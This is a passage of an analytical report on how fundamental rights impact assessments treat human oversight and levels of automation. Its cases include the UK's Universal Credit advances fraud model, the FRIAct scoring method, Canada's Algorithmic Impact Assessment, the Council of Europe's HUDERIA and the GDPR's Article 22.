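# Human oversight and the level of automation in assessing AI harm to equal treatment and freedom of expression

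## Degrees of automation, human oversight and the two rights

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means the arrangements that let people monitor it, understand its output, and override or stop it. The level of automation is how much of a decision the system makes by itself. Organisations that assess how an AI system may affect fundamental rights usually ask about both, and they often lower their risk estimate when a person can intervene. Whether this is justified depends partly on the right in question, because human checking works quite differently for equal treatment than for freedom of expression.

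A system run by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is a simple example of the problem. People who apply for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance to support them until their first payment. A machine-learning model estimates the probability that each request is fraudulent. Requests that no fraud control flags typically go through the same day. If the model rates a request as high risk, a DWP employee looks at the available information and approves or declines it. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's fairness assessment of the tool, calls this human decision "the ultimate safeguard". In Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, a spokesperson said that "real people always make the final call".

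In a written answer of October 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) stated that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Its advances model triggers a staff check before payment, which is a milder step than a fraud referral. A month later, the department was testing another model to select Universal Credit claims for review, and it again promised that staff would make all the decisions (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026).

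The caseworker makes the advances system safer in one way, because someone the model wrongly flags can still get the money, with a median delay of one day. But DWP found that between April 2024 and March 2025 the model flagged requests from non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate for UK nationals. Among the requests that reached them, caseworkers refused those from non-UK nationals at 0.97 times the rate for UK nationals, a difference that chance could easily explain.

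This example uses invented base rates to show the combined effect of those two ratios, because DWP withholds the scale of the model's use in its transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Suppose each group makes 1,000 requests, the model flags 100 from UK nationals, and staff refuse half of those. Then 50 UK nationals get their money after a check. Among non-UK nationals, the model flags 227, staff refuse about 110, and about 117 get their money after a check. The caseworkers have saved all of these people from a wrongful refusal, which is a real benefit. But non-UK nationals with sound requests still went through the extra check more than twice as often, because the model flags requests before caseworkers see them.

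DWP counts a flag as correct when the employee refuses payment, so it measures the model's accuracy against the human decision. If staff refused foreign claimants more often than the evidence warranted, the flags on wrongly refused claims would still count as correct. The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination", citing the human decision as a crucial reason, and said it would retrain the model to reduce the disparities.

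### Four levels of automation

A scale with four levels is enough for most purposes, though the scoring tools that organisations use divide it up in their own ways.

| Level | Hiring | Content moderation |
|---|---|---|
| **Information only:** the system supplies facts and a person forms the decision | Software pulls qualifications out of CVs; a recruiter chooses whom to interview | A tool translates a reported post and shows how fast it is spreading; a moderator decides what to do |
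| **Approval before effect:** the system proposes and nothing happens until a person agrees | Software proposes a list of rejections; a recruiter confirms each one before the emails go out | A classifier marks a post as probable hate speech; the post stays up until a moderator confirms |
| **Automatic with override:** the system acts and a person can reverse it | Software sends the rejections; a recruiter can reinstate an applicant | A classifier removes the post; a moderator can restore it, often after an appeal |
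| **Automatic without override:** the system acts and nobody can reverse it | An online form shuts out anyone who gives the wrong answer to a screening question, and no recruiter can reopen it | A filter blocks an upload that matches a list of banned files, with no route of appeal |

A system has a "human in the loop" if a person approves its decisions before they take effect, and a "human on the loop" if it acts automatically while a person monitors it. An override is any human decision that differs from what the system recommended or did.

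The level of automation describes a single decision, and one system may make several. In the advances model, refusals sit at approval before effect, since only an employee can decline a request. Low-risk requests can go through automatically. The model also selects whom to check automatically, sending referrals in real time without an employee approving them first. DWP's description of the tool as involving "no automated decision making" is therefore accurate for refusals of payment but not for this selection, which produces the 2.27 disparity. An assessor who asks only whether a person can step in will get a truthful yes and may still miss the decision that causes the disparity.

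The formal level of automation, which an organisation writes in its procedures, can also differ from the practical one. If a recruiter has one hour to confirm 400 proposed rejections, each applicant gets nine seconds. Formally this is approval before effect, but in practice the software is rejecting people. The same can happen when the software provides information only. If recruiters read just the first page of a ranked list, the ranking has in effect rejected everyone on page two. Lawyers meet the same gap in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on solely automated decisions, and in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) discusses the limits of human oversight in its chapter on problems with existing protections.

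The number of overrides is an ambiguous measure of the practical level of automation. A reviewer who approves 99 out of 100 proposals may be approving them without checking, or may be carefully checking a system that is right 99% of the time. Telling the two apart requires knowing the right answer for at least some of the cases.

Even a reviewer with enough time may not be an independent check. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output more than its accuracy warrants, may lead the reviewer to accept a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it.

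Selective adherence means that a person follows a system's advice mainly when it fits what they already believe, for example a stereotype about a group. A caseworker might accept a fraud warning about a foreign claimant but dismiss the same warning about a British one. The result may be worse for the foreign claimant than if the caseworker had followed every warning or none.

DWP has tried to keep caseworkers from relying on its model. It does not show them risk scores or tell them which cases the model referred, and it mixes control cases in with the high-risk ones. This leaves caseworkers little to defer to, but because they cannot tell which cases came from the model, they also cannot notice if it refers too many of one kind. Hiding the score also does not remove whatever a caseworker already believed about the claimant.

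### Equal treatment

The right to equal treatment forbids discrimination based on a protected characteristic, a trait that the law singles out. Britain's Equality Act 2010 lists nine: sex, race, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. EU law has its own lists, which overlap heavily with this one.

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, as when a recruiter's software marks down applicants for being women. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot justify the rule by showing that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A rule against gaps in employment, for example, looks neutral but most disadvantages women who have taken time out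 to raise children. American law has the related concept of disparate impact.

Machine-learning systems tend to raise concerns about indirect discrimination, because a model can find proxies for a trait that is not among its inputs. IMA (2026), the British watchdog for the rights of EU citizens, asked DWP whether nationality was a risk factor in the advances model. After a site visit and a review of confidential material, it was satisfied that neither nationality nor anything similar was one. The model still flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, so an assurance about inputs cannot rule out indirect discrimination. The disparity alone does not prove unlawful discrimination, since the department can argue that preventing fraud justifies it, and it reports that the model is about three times as good at finding fraud as a random control sample.

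DWP also maintains that nationality is not a protected characteristic. This appears to conflict with section 9 of the Equality Act, which defines race to include nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal DWP analysis, from February 2024, counted nationality among the protected characteristics and found significant disparities on every one it covered.

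### Freedom of expression

Freedom of expression, protected by Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 11 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, covers holding opinions and giving and receiving information. Any measure that restricts this freedom is an interference. Obvious examples are orders to delete a post, blocked websites and fines for speaking. A measure can also interfere by making people afraid to say things they lawfully could, which lawyers call a chilling effect.

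An interference is a violation only if it fails one of three tests. It must have a basis in law clear enough for people to foresee what it forbids (legality). It must pursue a legitimate aim, such as protecting the rights of others. And it must be proportionate, which rules out a sweeping measure where a narrower one would do. The European Parliament and Council applied these tests in the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. They accept that the ban interferes with freedom of expression, but defend it on the grounds that it is prescribed by law, protects the rights of others, and covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented.

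Freedom of expression is harder to apply to social media companies because the right primarily binds states. A platform that deletes a post under its own rules is not a public authority, but its deletions still determine what millions of people can say in practice, and laws often pressure it to delete. The relevant harm is over-removal, the deletion or restriction of speech that is lawful and follows the platform's rules.

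### Why one reviewer can help one right more than the other

The benefits caseworker sees only the files the model flagged. Among those, she refuses British and foreign claimants at nearly the same rate, so the treatment looks equal to her. The disparity shows up only when someone compares the people the model flagged with all the people it let through, whose files she never sees. More time per file or better training in how to judge a file would not help her find it, because this sort of discrimination is a property of the whole set of decisions and has to be found with statistics.

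Testing for bias also requires data on who belongs to which group, which organisations often lack. DWP could test only one protected characteristic, age, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions. The model flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.80 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, yet staff refused the older group's flagged requests only 0.58 times as often. In the EU, the Parliament and Council have widened the legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias. It previously covered providers of high-risk systems, who develop a system or put it on the market, and now also covers deployers, the organisations that use a system under their own authority. Deployers may use sensitive data for this purpose only exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

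A competent moderator who has the post, the rule and some context can often tell whether removing the post was a mistake. For example, if a classifier deletes a post that quotes a racist insult in order to condemn it, one person can correct the error by reviewing that post alone.

A human moderator cannot keep up with the number of automated removals. Suppose a platform's software removes 100,000 posts a day and one in ten removals is wrong. If moderators spent one minute on every removal to find the 10,000 mistakes, the platform would need more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Delay also matters, because a call to join this afternoon's demonstration is of little use if a moderator restores it next week. Requiring human approval before removal would avoid that loss, but threats and harassment would then stay up while they waited for review, and these also drive people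 out of the conversation.

Giving human reviewers discretion can protect freedom of expression but put equal treatment at risk. A moderator needs discretion to recognise satire or a reclaimed slur, but in a benefits office or a hiring department it also allows selective adherence. A single system can harm both rights. If a classifier deletes lawful posts in one dialect more often than in another, a moderator could correct each deletion as a harm to expression but would probably not see the discrimination between dialects.

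### What Article 27 of the AI Act requires

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some deployers to write a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must write one for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, except those in critical infrastructure. The requirement also applies to any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

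This leaves out much of the table above. Hiring is on the Annex III list, so a city council that screens applicants with AI will have to carry out an assessment, but a supermarket chain using the same software will not. Content moderation is not on the list, and the largest platforms assess their effects on expression under a separate law, the Digital Services Act.

The contents, in the text reproduced as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, come to six items. The deployer must give:

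- a description of the process in which it will use the system;
- the period and frequency of use;
- the categories of people and groups the use is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the provider has disclosed;
- a description of how it will implement human oversight, according to the provider's instructions for use;
- the measures it will take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms.

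The item on oversight calls for a description, so a benefits office could apparently meet it by writing that a caseworker reviews every flagged request, without reporting how long each review takes or how often the caseworker disagrees. The Act's drafters clearly thought of oversight as a remedy. Recital 96, part of the explanatory preamble that accompanies the article in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, lists human oversight and complaint handling as measures that "could be instrumental in mitigating risks to fundamental rights". The word "could" is reasonable, but it leaves the deployer to work out whether these measures reduce the risks. A disparity like the one in the advances model belongs under the items on affected groups and specific risks, and a deployer that describes only its oversight arrangements has not addressed it.

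In similar cases, deployers may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, but they must update any information that goes out of date. They send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products.

Many deployers will already have written a data protection impact assessment, which Article 35 of the GDPR requires when processing personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. In the original AI Act, the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) was to "complement" that document. The amended wording, which also appears in *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, lets a deployer cross-refer to the relevant sections or include them in the FRIA where they already meet one of its obligations. This saves work, but the deployer must still cover whatever the earlier assessment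 left out, and an assessment that concentrated on privacy may contain little about unequal treatment.

The FRIA duty in Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but for the uses listed in Annex III it now applies from 2 December 2027. On 24 July 2026, the EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It took effect on 27 July and, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes, postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems. The legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

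The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps to run the Act, has to supply a template questionnaire, but only a draft exists as of early December 2026. The draft came out on 16 November with an explanatory notice, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. It follows the structure of Article 27, and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to it. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office has been recruiting deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. Deployers will have to use the template once it is final. Public bodies that want to start sooner can use *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, a five-phase method by the civil-society group ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights.

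## How assessment forms score automation and human control

Risk managers distinguish between inherent risk, which a system would pose without safeguards, and residual risk, which remains once safeguards are in place. The level of automation mainly affects inherent risk, because a system that decides by itself can do more damage than one that only supplies facts. Human oversight is a safeguard, so its effect should appear as the difference between the two risks. If an assessor records both, readers can see how much the final estimate depends on staff catching the system's mistakes. They cannot see this from residual risk alone, which may be rated the same for a harmless system and for a dangerous one with a trusted supervisor.

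### The automation question in FRIAct

FRIAct is a method for carrying out the assessments that Article 27 of the AI Act requires. Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues present it in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* as a repeatable way for deployers to score the risk to each right. Seven of the ten authors work at Intesa Sanpaolo, a large Italian bank, and the others at Bocconi University and the Católica Global School of Law. The bank has a practical reason to want such a method because Article 27 covers credit scoring.

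The method combines a questionnaire with a matrix of rights. The questionnaire opens with unscored questions about the system's purpose and the people it affects. The multiple-choice questions that follow are grouped into sections such as data, transparency and human oversight, and each answer has a risk level from 1 to 10. The assessor averages the levels within each section, then averages the sections to get the "questionnaire risk indicator". If the assessor has to choose one of the few "blocking" answers, the assessment stops, and the organisation must change the system before trying again.

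The human oversight section begins with the degree of automation:

| Answer | Risk level |
|---|---|
| A person decides and the system only adds information | 1–2 |
| The system's decisions take effect only after a person reviews or approves them | 3–4 |
| The decision relies on the system, but a person can override it | 5–10 |
| The decision relies entirely on the system and nobody can override it | Blocking |

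These are almost exactly the four levels of automation described earlier, and they have the same weakness. An assessor can answer from the written procedure alone. The employer whose recruiter has nine seconds to confirm each rejection would score a 3 or a 4, because a person approves every decision before it takes effect. The next band, from 5 to 10, is wide enough to separate a careful override from a nominal one, but it has no criteria for choosing a number within it.

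An assessor also gives only one answer for the whole system. For the UK's advances model, an assessor considering refusals would choose 3 or 4, while one considering how the model selects claimants for checks would have to look further down the table. Arguably, nobody can override a referral before the claimant has suffered the delay, in which case the blocking answer would be right.

In the section's last three questions, the assessor states whether someone can stop the system, whether staff have had specific training and can consult guidelines, and whether they can get support when something goes wrong. The lack of a stop function or of any training is a blocking issue.

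### From the answers to a score

In the matrix, the assessor can consider all 50 rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and gives each relevant one three scores from 1 to 10. Intensity is the gravity of the worst conceivable harm. Effort of remediation is how hard that harm would be to correct, from trivial to nearly impracticable. Likelihood is the probability that the system will make an error that damages the right, where 1 or 2 means "only under exceptional conditions" and 9 or 10 means almost certain without major safeguards.

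The assessor then calculates:

- severity = (intensity + effort of remediation) / 2
- impact = severity × probability
- score = 0.3 × questionnaire indicator + 0.7 × impact

Before deployment, the probability score is the likelihood score. After deployment, it is the average of the likelihood score and a robustness score, which is 10 minus the system's accuracy out of 10. A system that is right 80% of the time gets a robustness score of 2, and a lower score is better.

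Impact can run from 1 to 100, so the questionnaire indicator needs converting to a similar scale. Cosentini and colleagues say they rescale it to run from 1 to 100, but their example multiplies it by ten, which turns 3.1 into 31 and makes 10 the lowest possible value. A scale that started at 1 would turn 3.1 into about 24, which would change the final score by only two points.

A system with a score below 50 passes. If the score is at least 50 but below 75, the organisation must take mitigation or monitoring measures and repeat the scoring before development can go ahead. If the score is 75 or more, the organisation must reconsider the system.

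The automation question has little influence on this score. It is one of four questions in one of six sections of a questionnaire that counts for 30% of the total. Changing the answer from 1 to 10, the entire range short of blocking, adds about 1.1 points out of 100. Changing all four oversight answers from 1 to 10 adds 4.5 points. Most of the credit for oversight comes from the matrix, where the assessor has to estimate what the human reviewer will achieve.

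### The LoanLens example

FRIAct's worked example is an invented bank that expects about 1,000 loan applications a week. Its machine-learning model gives each applicant a credit score from 1 to 100, using their repayment history, cash flow, wealth and any warning signs. A chatbot called LoanLens reports this score to a loan officer and answers questions about the applicant's documents. Scores up to 40 are red, those up to 70 are yellow, and higher scores are green. Applicants with a green score are eligible for faster approval. The officer makes the final decision and can override the score but must give reasons for doing so.

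The assessment rates this system's automation at 1, as if the system's score were just extra information for the officer. That rating seems too low. Officers have to explain their decision only when they depart from the score, which looks more like relying on the system with the option to override it. Even so, changing the answer from 1 to 5 would add only half a point to the assessment's final score.

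The assumptions in the matrix matter far more. For human dignity, intensity is set at 10, on the grounds that a wrongful refusal severely violates a person's dignity. Effort of remediation is set at 2 and likelihood at 1, so severity and impact are both 6. With a questionnaire indicator of 31, the score is 13.5, well below 50.

They score nine rights in this way, with intensities from 6 to 10 and final scores between 12.1 and 13.5. Remediation is 2 and likelihood is 1 for all nine, and they attribute both values to "the strong presence of the human oversight component". They reason that an officer who stands between the credit score and the applicant will notice errors sooner and can correct them.

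Suppose instead that the oversight does not work. Officers nearly always accept the score, and the bank learns of a wrongful refusal only when an applicant complains months later, after losing the house they wanted to buy. The right-hand column below illustrates this case with invented scores, not results from the paper. The scores are 8 for remediation (complex and slow), 7 for likelihood (expected in normal operation) and 7 for the oversight section of the questionnaire.

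| Human dignity | As published | If oversight fails |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 10 | 10 |
| Effort of remediation | 2 | 8 |
| Severity | 6 | 9 |
| Likelihood | 1 | 7 |
| Impact | 6 | 63 |
| Oversight section of the questionnaire | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Questionnaire indicator | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Score | 13.5 | 56.4 |
| Result | Passes | Needs mitigation or monitoring |

The system and the gravity of the harm are the same in both columns, so the gap of almost 43 points is the value the assessor places on human oversight. A reader who saw only the 13.5 could not tell how large that value is. In effect, 56.4 is close to an inherent risk score and 13.5 is the residual risk score.

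Only three of those 43 points come from the questionnaire. Likelihood has the largest effect. Changing it alone would raise the score to 38.7, while changing remediation alone would raise it to 15.6. Changing both raises the score above 50 because the formula multiplies severity by probability.

A very frequent harm can also score too low if the assessor assumes it is easy to remedy. If the assessor leaves remediation at 2 but sets likelihood at 9, the score is 47.1, and a system almost certain to inflict a harm of the greatest possible intensity would pass without further measures.

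### What the credit for oversight rests on

The same belief about oversight enters the LoanLens calculation in three places: the questionnaire, the effort of remediation and the likelihood. Some of this overlap is deliberate. The questionnaire is meant to inform the matrix, so that poor data governance, for example, leads the assessor to choose a higher likelihood. A loan officer could also prevent some errors and help repair others, and it would be reasonable to credit both. But all three entries depend on the officer being effective. If the officer isn't, all three are wrong in the same direction, and the assessor has no independent figure that might reveal the mistake.

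The evidence for that belief is thin, because the questionnaire covers whether oversight exists, not its results. An assessor can report that staff have a stop button, training, guidelines and technical support without knowing how many wrong scores they correct, how long they spend on each application or how often their overrides are mistaken. LoanLens is fictitious, so no such data could exist, but the assessment does not make its low values conditional on a test.

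Officers would probably have to catch nearly all of the model's wrongful rejections to keep the harm small. The bank is willing to use the credit model once it classifies at least 80% of cases correctly. At that minimum, it would get 200 of the 1,000 weekly applications wrong. Suppose half of these errors are good applicants whom the model marks as bad risks, and officers approve nine out of ten of them. Ten people a week, or roughly 500 a year, would still be refused a loan they should have received.

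Many assessors would call the harm unlikely because a single applicant has a 1% chance of experiencing it, yet it happens at the bank every week. The likelihood scale does not specify whether to rate the chance for one applicant or for the bank as a whole, and the two can lead to very different scores for systems that make thousands of decisions. The matrix also has no separate entry for the number of people affected, although an assessor could reflect it in the intensity.

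After deployment, the assessor can use real performance data, but only for the system. The bank's minimum accuracy of 80% gives a robustness of 2, which raises the impact on dignity from 6 to 9. The questionnaire also has a new section on ownership, where the outside chatbot model scores 10, and the indicator rises from 3.1 to 4.1. The FRIAct score is now 18.6. If accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance on a yes-or-no question, and the other entries stayed the same, the score would be only about 25. That score would not keep the model out of use, although the bank's accuracy rule would.

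#### Equal treatment

The nine rights in the example do not include non-discrimination (Article 21 of the Charter). This omission is strange for a credit system, especially since Cosentini and colleagues identify young people with little credit history, foreigners, women and people with disabilities earlier in the same assessment as groups that biased scoring might harm. Their guidance for assessors also includes Article 21 questions written for credit decisions, such as whether the system treats applicants equally regardless of nationality or gender. Their summary of the paper lists non-discrimination among the rights the matrix quantifies for LoanLens, but no score for it appears.

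Two of the nine rows, on older people and on people with disabilities, partly cover equal treatment. But the reasoning in them is about how badly a wrongful refusal would hurt people in these groups, not whether the system refuses them more often than others. No row covers sex or ethnic origin.

Adding Article 21 with the same remediation of 2 and likelihood of 1 would not solve the problem, because those values assume that an officer can see an error in the file. An officer cannot see a disparity between groups there, just as the benefits caseworker could not. The likelihood for this right should depend on statistical tests across all applications, including those that officers approved.

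The questionnaire is better on this point than the matrix. It requires an assessor to stop if nobody has analysed the input data for bias, or if nobody has collected the relevant and available data for checking whether the algorithm disadvantages particular groups. The second rule could have halted the advances model, which DWP could test for unequal treatment only by age. But the model might still have passed, because the rule covers only data that is available. The LoanLens bank also plans to monitor fairness every month, and this monitoring deserves more of the credit given to the officers.

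#### Freedom of expression

FRIAct can cover freedom of expression too, although the LoanLens assessment does not score it. Its guiding questions on Article 11 of the Charter include whether a system might suppress certain viewpoints, filter content unfairly or reduce the diversity of media sources. These questions are a sensible start, but the answers would be hard to turn into numbers.

The form defines effort of remediation as the measures and resources needed to address and potentially reverse the harm. For a platform that deletes lawful posts, this definition makes both a low and a high score defensible. A moderator can restore a post with one click, which suggests a 1. But if the post was a call to a demonstration that has already taken place, restoring it repairs almost nothing, which suggests a 9. With an intensity of 6 and a likelihood of 7, a score of 1 gives an impact of 24.5 and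 a score of 9 gives an impact of 52.5.

The automation bands also score more human control as lower risk in every case. A platform that left every suspected threat online until a moderator approved its removal would get a 3 or a 4, a better score than a platform that removed threats at once and allowed appeals. That ranking is right for someone whose lawful post was flagged, but it may well be wrong for someone who stops posting because the threats stay up. The bands also don't account for a reviewer whose selective adherence increases risk. A human reviewer can leave the FRIAct score unchanged or reduce it, but the form gives an assessor no obvious way to record that a reviewer adds risk.

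### The case for using numbers

Cosentini and colleagues defend scoring on practical grounds. A deployer gets a separate score for each right, can see which rights need attention, and can repeat the calculation after making changes or when performance data come in. They suggest reassessing at least every 12 to 18 months. Thresholds also link the result to an action, so an organisation cannot just describe a serious risk and continue as before.

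FRIAct describes its 30/70 weights as "of course arbitrary" and as a starting point for further work, and describes its thresholds the same way. A pass at 49 and a failure at 51 are therefore not meaningfully different. An organisation that adopted FRIAct would need to decide how much to trust a result near the threshold.

The LoanLens recalculation is possible only because the numbers were published. Anyone who thinks a likelihood of 1 is too optimistic can replace it and see how the score changes. A written assessment that concluded "trained officers review every application, so the risk is low" might rest on the same assumption, but it would be much harder to see how much the conclusion depended on it. A simple improvement would be to publish two scores for every right, one with the oversight credit and one without, and the evidence for the difference.

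### Canada's points and impact levels

Canadian federal departments must assess automated systems that make or support administrative decisions, which affect people's legal rights, privileges or interests. Using the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, they answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk points give a "raw impact score", which roughly measures inherent risk. The department deducts 15% from this score if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, and nothing otherwise. The result is the "current score", the tool's closest equivalent to residual risk.

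The automation question is in the impact section, which has 20 questions and a maximum of 52 points. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), departments choose between full automation, where the system makes the decision, and partial automation, where it supports an officer with assessments, recommendations or intermediate decisions. This scale is coarser than FRIAct's, since "partial" covers both a tool that retrieves facts and one that proposes a refusal. But departments must also report whether the system makes assessments that require judgement or discretion, and whether it does anything that people do not currently do. For example, if a system added a new fraud check, the department would have to report this new function even if an officer always made the final decision.

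The Secretariat's page explaining the tool lists the maximum score for each section but not for each question. Completed assessments can give more detail. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which comes from an older version of the tool, prints points beside answers. It covers a machine-learning system meant to reduce the work of recalculating employment insurance benefits.

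Few of the mitigation questions concern human control. A department states whether it logs overrides, whether it trains staff about automation bias, and whether it has ways to ensure that the decision-maker uses the system impartially. The last question implies that the decision-maker can also be a source of unfairness. Depending on how many points each question carries, a department could do badly on all of these and still reach the 80% threshold through its answers on data quality, consultation and privacy. A department with excellent human review gets no reduction if its other answers leave it below the threshold.

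The deduction is capped at 15%, so oversight cannot do for a Canadian system what it does for LoanLens. A system with the maximum of 169 risk points would keep 85% of them after the full deduction, which would still place it in the highest of the four impact levels. Each level covers a quarter of the percentage scale, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact".

The impact level then determines how much people must be involved. Under the version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in force in April 2024, systems at Levels I and II could decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, the process had to include specific points for human intervention, and a person had to make the final decision. Staff had to complete training courses at Level III and recurring courses at Level IV, which also required a way to verify that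 they had taken them. The Secretariat has since amended the directive, but under its current guidance the extent of human involvement still depends on the impact level.

Canada requires a human decision-maker when the risk is high, rather than treating the presence of one as a reason to call the risk low, as in the LoanLens example. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat makes clear that carrying out the required measures does not change the level. A department therefore cannot lower a Level III system to Level I by putting an officer in charge of it, although choosing partial over full automation may affect the original score.

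Under the 2024 rules, the mitigation deduction could still allow one extra point to remove the requirement for a human to make the final decision. A system with 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, starts at Level III. If the department earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II. With 61 points, it stays at Level III. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* warns more generally that scores from such tools can create additional risk when people make errors or misinterpret them, especially where documentation and guidance are lacking.

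Missing information can also lower the score. A department that does not know an answer must select the option with the fewest points. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit, but not for risk questions, where a department that has never investigated a possible problem may look safer than one that has.

Departments cannot avoid the assessment by having an officer make the final decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explicitly includes systems with a human in the loop, such as a tool that summarises a client's file for an officer, one that estimates the probability of fraud in a transaction, and one that filters job applicants before the interview stage. It leaves out a simple rule that excludes people under 18 because the regulations require it, as the rule does not replace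 anyone's judgement. A Canadian version of the advances model would almost certainly need an assessment.

The tool has some strengths in assessing equal treatment. Departments must report whether they have examined the system's variables as possible proxies for protected characteristics, and whether they have compared its performance across gender, age, race, language and disability. If they found differences, they must state whether these are justified and whether they have dealt with the consequences. Freedom of expression is covered in much less detail. It would come under a general question about the effect on people's rights or freedoms, and the directive does not cover content moderation by private platforms.

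### HUDERIA and the problem of illusory oversight

The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, has taken a less numerical approach. Its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is voluntary guidance on assessing how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states, approved the methodology in February 2025 and the first part of the supporting model on 25 February 2026. This part contains resources for the context-based risk analysis (COBRA), normally the first step in an assessment.

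COBRA has four steps. A team first describes the system, including the degree of human intervention and the people it may affect. The team then looks for risk factors in the system's purpose, design and use, maps the possible effects on rights, and decides how much further assessment the system needs. Risk factors are conditions associated with a higher chance of harm, and the team should investigate them without assuming that each one causes harm.

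A high level of automation is one of these factors, and closeness to the decision is another. A system that takes, reviews or substantially informs a decision may pose a higher risk than one that gives only peripheral support. Including systems that substantially inform a decision is useful because it would cover the recruiter's ranked list.

The Council of Europe also warns that people may stay involved but increasingly over-rely on the system, which creates an "illusory" sense of meaningful oversight. Such a system could get a low automation score in FRIAct, even though a team using COBRA should treat the same situation as a danger. Other prompts concern whether operators have enough training to intervene effectively, and whether the designers made it possible to override a decision both before and after it takes effect. Those responsible for oversight should have competence and authority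 as well as training.

Human oversight also counts as a safeguard in this guidance. For example, if developers use a new technique with no track record in the sector, the team can respond with enhanced oversight, an independent expert review or a carefully supervised pilot. Automation can raise the inherent risk, and effective oversight can lower the residual risk. The guidance does not specify the size of either effect.

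The team assesses each possible harm by its scale (how serious it is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long), reversibility (whether those people can return to something like their situation before the harm) and probability. It may combine these in a formula, a matrix or a written judgement. Some of the gaps in FRIAct would be easier to avoid here, because the team has to consider the number of people affected and a platform could not call a deletion fully reversible merely because the restore button still works.

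Scope also includes a group's "level of exposure", the proportion of its members whom the system harms. This measure suits equal treatment well. A team calculating it for the advances model would compare the shares of UK and non-UK nationals who go through an extra check.

The Council of Europe leaves the choice of method to the authorities or project teams, so two of them could identify the same risk of illusory oversight and give it quite different weight. One could even adopt FRIAct's formula and its generous assumptions. The Council of Europe presents the resources as illustrative, not as best practice or minimum standards.

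### Assessments without a score

The Dutch government's Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), from July 2021, is an earlier model for public bodies. Its users discuss why they want an algorithm, what data and techniques it will use, and how they will act on its output, including what role people will have in the decision. They then examine which rights it affects, how serious the interference is and whether the purpose justifies it. A court would approach freedom of expression similarly, giving the necessity and proportionality of a restriction as much weight as the probability of an error. Users may judge that automation makes the interference more serious or that human oversight makes it more acceptable, but FRAIA assigns no fixed value to either.

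The guide that ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published in December 2025 is also qualitative, with no formula that subtracts a set number of points for a human reviewer. Deployers judge how far automation raises the inherent risk and how far oversight reduces it, and they give reasons for both. This avoids the false precision of a score like 13.5, but the quality of the assessment then depends heavily on whether someone taking part demands evidence that the reviewer makes a difference.

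The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts completed in July 2025, gives human oversight yet another role. The code is for companies that develop such models, and its safety chapter covers large-scale "systemic" risks. The chapter lists the level of human oversight, such as the model's degree of autonomy, as a possible source of those risks. The concern is too little oversight, so the code treats it as part of the inherent risk. A developer has to consider how much people will control the model when assessing how dangerous it could be, before taking safeguards into account.

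## Legal tests of whether a human really decides

Assessment forms can treat human control as a matter of degree, but a law usually has to classify a decision as either automated or not. If the decision counts as automated, the person it affects gains rights and the organisation gains duties, most of which would not otherwise apply. An organisation therefore has a reason to put a person into the process, even if that person never changes anything.

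### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

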